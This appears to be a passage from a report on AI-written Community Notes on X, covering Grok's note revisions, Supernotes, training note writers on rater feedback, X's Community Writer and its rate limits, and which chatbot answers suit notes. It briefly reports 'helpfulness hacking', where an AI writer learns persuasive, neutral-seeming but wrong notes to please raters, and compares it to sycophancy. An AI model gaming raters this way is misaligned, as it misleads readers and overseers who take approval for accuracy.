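Grok adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2% of those expressing a value judgement. The final versions scored higher than the first drafts, and notes that went through more revisions improved more. Some of this improvement may be due to chance, because Grok revises badly rated notes more readily, and a note with an unusually low first score will often score higher the next time even if the revision adds nothing.

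Despite the revisions, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. The researchers point to a shortage of raters. Collaborative notes had a median of five raters, against 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human ones, and only 40.9% of those who rated a first version also rated the second. They suggest carrying ratings over from earlier versions and making it clearer that written suggestions are optional.

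Supernotes (De et al., 2024) would require less work from contributors. A language model combines notes people have already proposed into several new candidates. Another model predicts how each member of a simulated jury would rate them, and the software ranks the candidates by the combined predictions. For the post about Biden and medical debt, this could have combined the useful parts of three hidden notes into one. De et al. tested the method on recruited participants rather than on X. The simulated jury also predicts people's opinions without checking the facts, so people would still need to approve the result.

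### How ratings train the writer

Li and colleagues propose training AI writers with raters' judgements, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. First, a reward model learns from past ratings to predict how different kinds of people would rate a new note. The software combines these predictions to estimate the helpfulness score bridging would give the note. Training then adjusts the writer to produce notes with higher predicted scores. This method rewards notes that people with different viewpoints would approve, whereas ordinary preference training can reward an answer that pleases only a majority.

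X already trains its own AI writer, the Community Writer, on data from Community Notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at X's parent company, SpaceXAI, describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings.

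Past ratings affect the software's work at several stages. One model predicts which posts are likely to earn a helpful note. A version of Grok trained on what people found helpful then researches the post and writes a draft, as does a standard version of Grok. Several filters check the drafts, including one that compares each draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. After a note goes to raters, the software tracks the ratings and can delete the note after as few as three if it is likely to fail.

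People still contribute notes that the AI writers miss. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had only AI-written notes and 30% had only human ones. Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that people were satisfied with what the AI had written, but in some cases there may have been nobody else willing to research the post.

### Could AI writers overwhelm or mislead the raters?

AI can produce notes much faster than people can rate them. In practice, a note needs at least ten ratings before X can display it, and Miller and colleagues report that 54% of the notes still awaiting a decision had fewer. R Street estimates that if raters had properly reviewed 7,040 neglected AI notes, X would have displayed another 6,193 notes. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes the neglected notes would have done as well as those raters had already decided on.

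X protects its raters by limiting what AI writers can submit. A new writer must pass quality checks on 50 test notes before raters see its work. Its daily limit then depends on its hit rate, which is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, divided by all the notes counted. If 25 of 100 notes are rated helpful, 5 are rated not helpful and 70 are undecided, the hit rate is 20%. At that rate, the limit is 500 notes a day, the maximum. At 10%, it is only 50. A system for assistants could use similar limits and prioritize the claims that reach the most people.

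However, a writer can also raise its hit rate by learning to please raters. Li and colleagues call this "helpfulness hacking" and warn that a note could be persuasive and seem neutral but still be wrong. Sycophantic assistants pose a similar problem. Bridging makes flattery harder, but it doesn't help if both sides miss the same error.

Raters in Li and Bakker's study were more likely to credit AI notes than human ones with good sources and neutral language. But in unfavourable ratings of notes on matched posts, raters called AI notes incorrect about as often (24.0%) as human ones (22.6%). The AI notes' advantage may therefore have come more from sourcing and tone than from making fewer mistakes. Miller and colleagues also measure success by whether raters approve a note, which doesn't establish that it is true.

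Experts could check a random sample of approved notes, and developers could use the errors they find to correct the training of the AI note writer. Li and colleagues also suggest showing raters a debate between two AI systems about a note. When the notes are on an assistant's answers, the note writer should preferably run on a different model from the assistant, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

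### Which answers are suitable for notes?

Notes would work best for public facts that many people ask about and somebody can verify. For example, members of House086 corrected the chatbot's false claim about insurance cover for a lymphoma drug, but only on their forum. A note could show that correction to the next patient who asked a chatbot. Notes would also suit a software function that no longer works or a widespread medical myth.

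AI note writers already do well on some of these subjects. In Li and Bakker's study, the AI writer outperformed people most on posts about health and medicine and on those about conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which its tools were not designed to detect.

Breaking news is less suitable for notes because many people may have read a false claim before raters approve a correction. Facts about a small town or an obscure program might come up too rarely to justify the work. On contested political questions, even an accurate note may stay hidden because bridging requires support from raters who usually disagree.

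Personal advice is the poorest fit for community notes. If someone asks whether to apologise to their sister, the answer depends on what happened between them. Removing those details for privacy would leave raters with almost nothing to judge, and keeping them would expose the family. But personal advice can include facts that apply to many people. If a tenant asks whether to fight an eviction and the assistant gives the wrong legal deadline for responding, a note could correct it.
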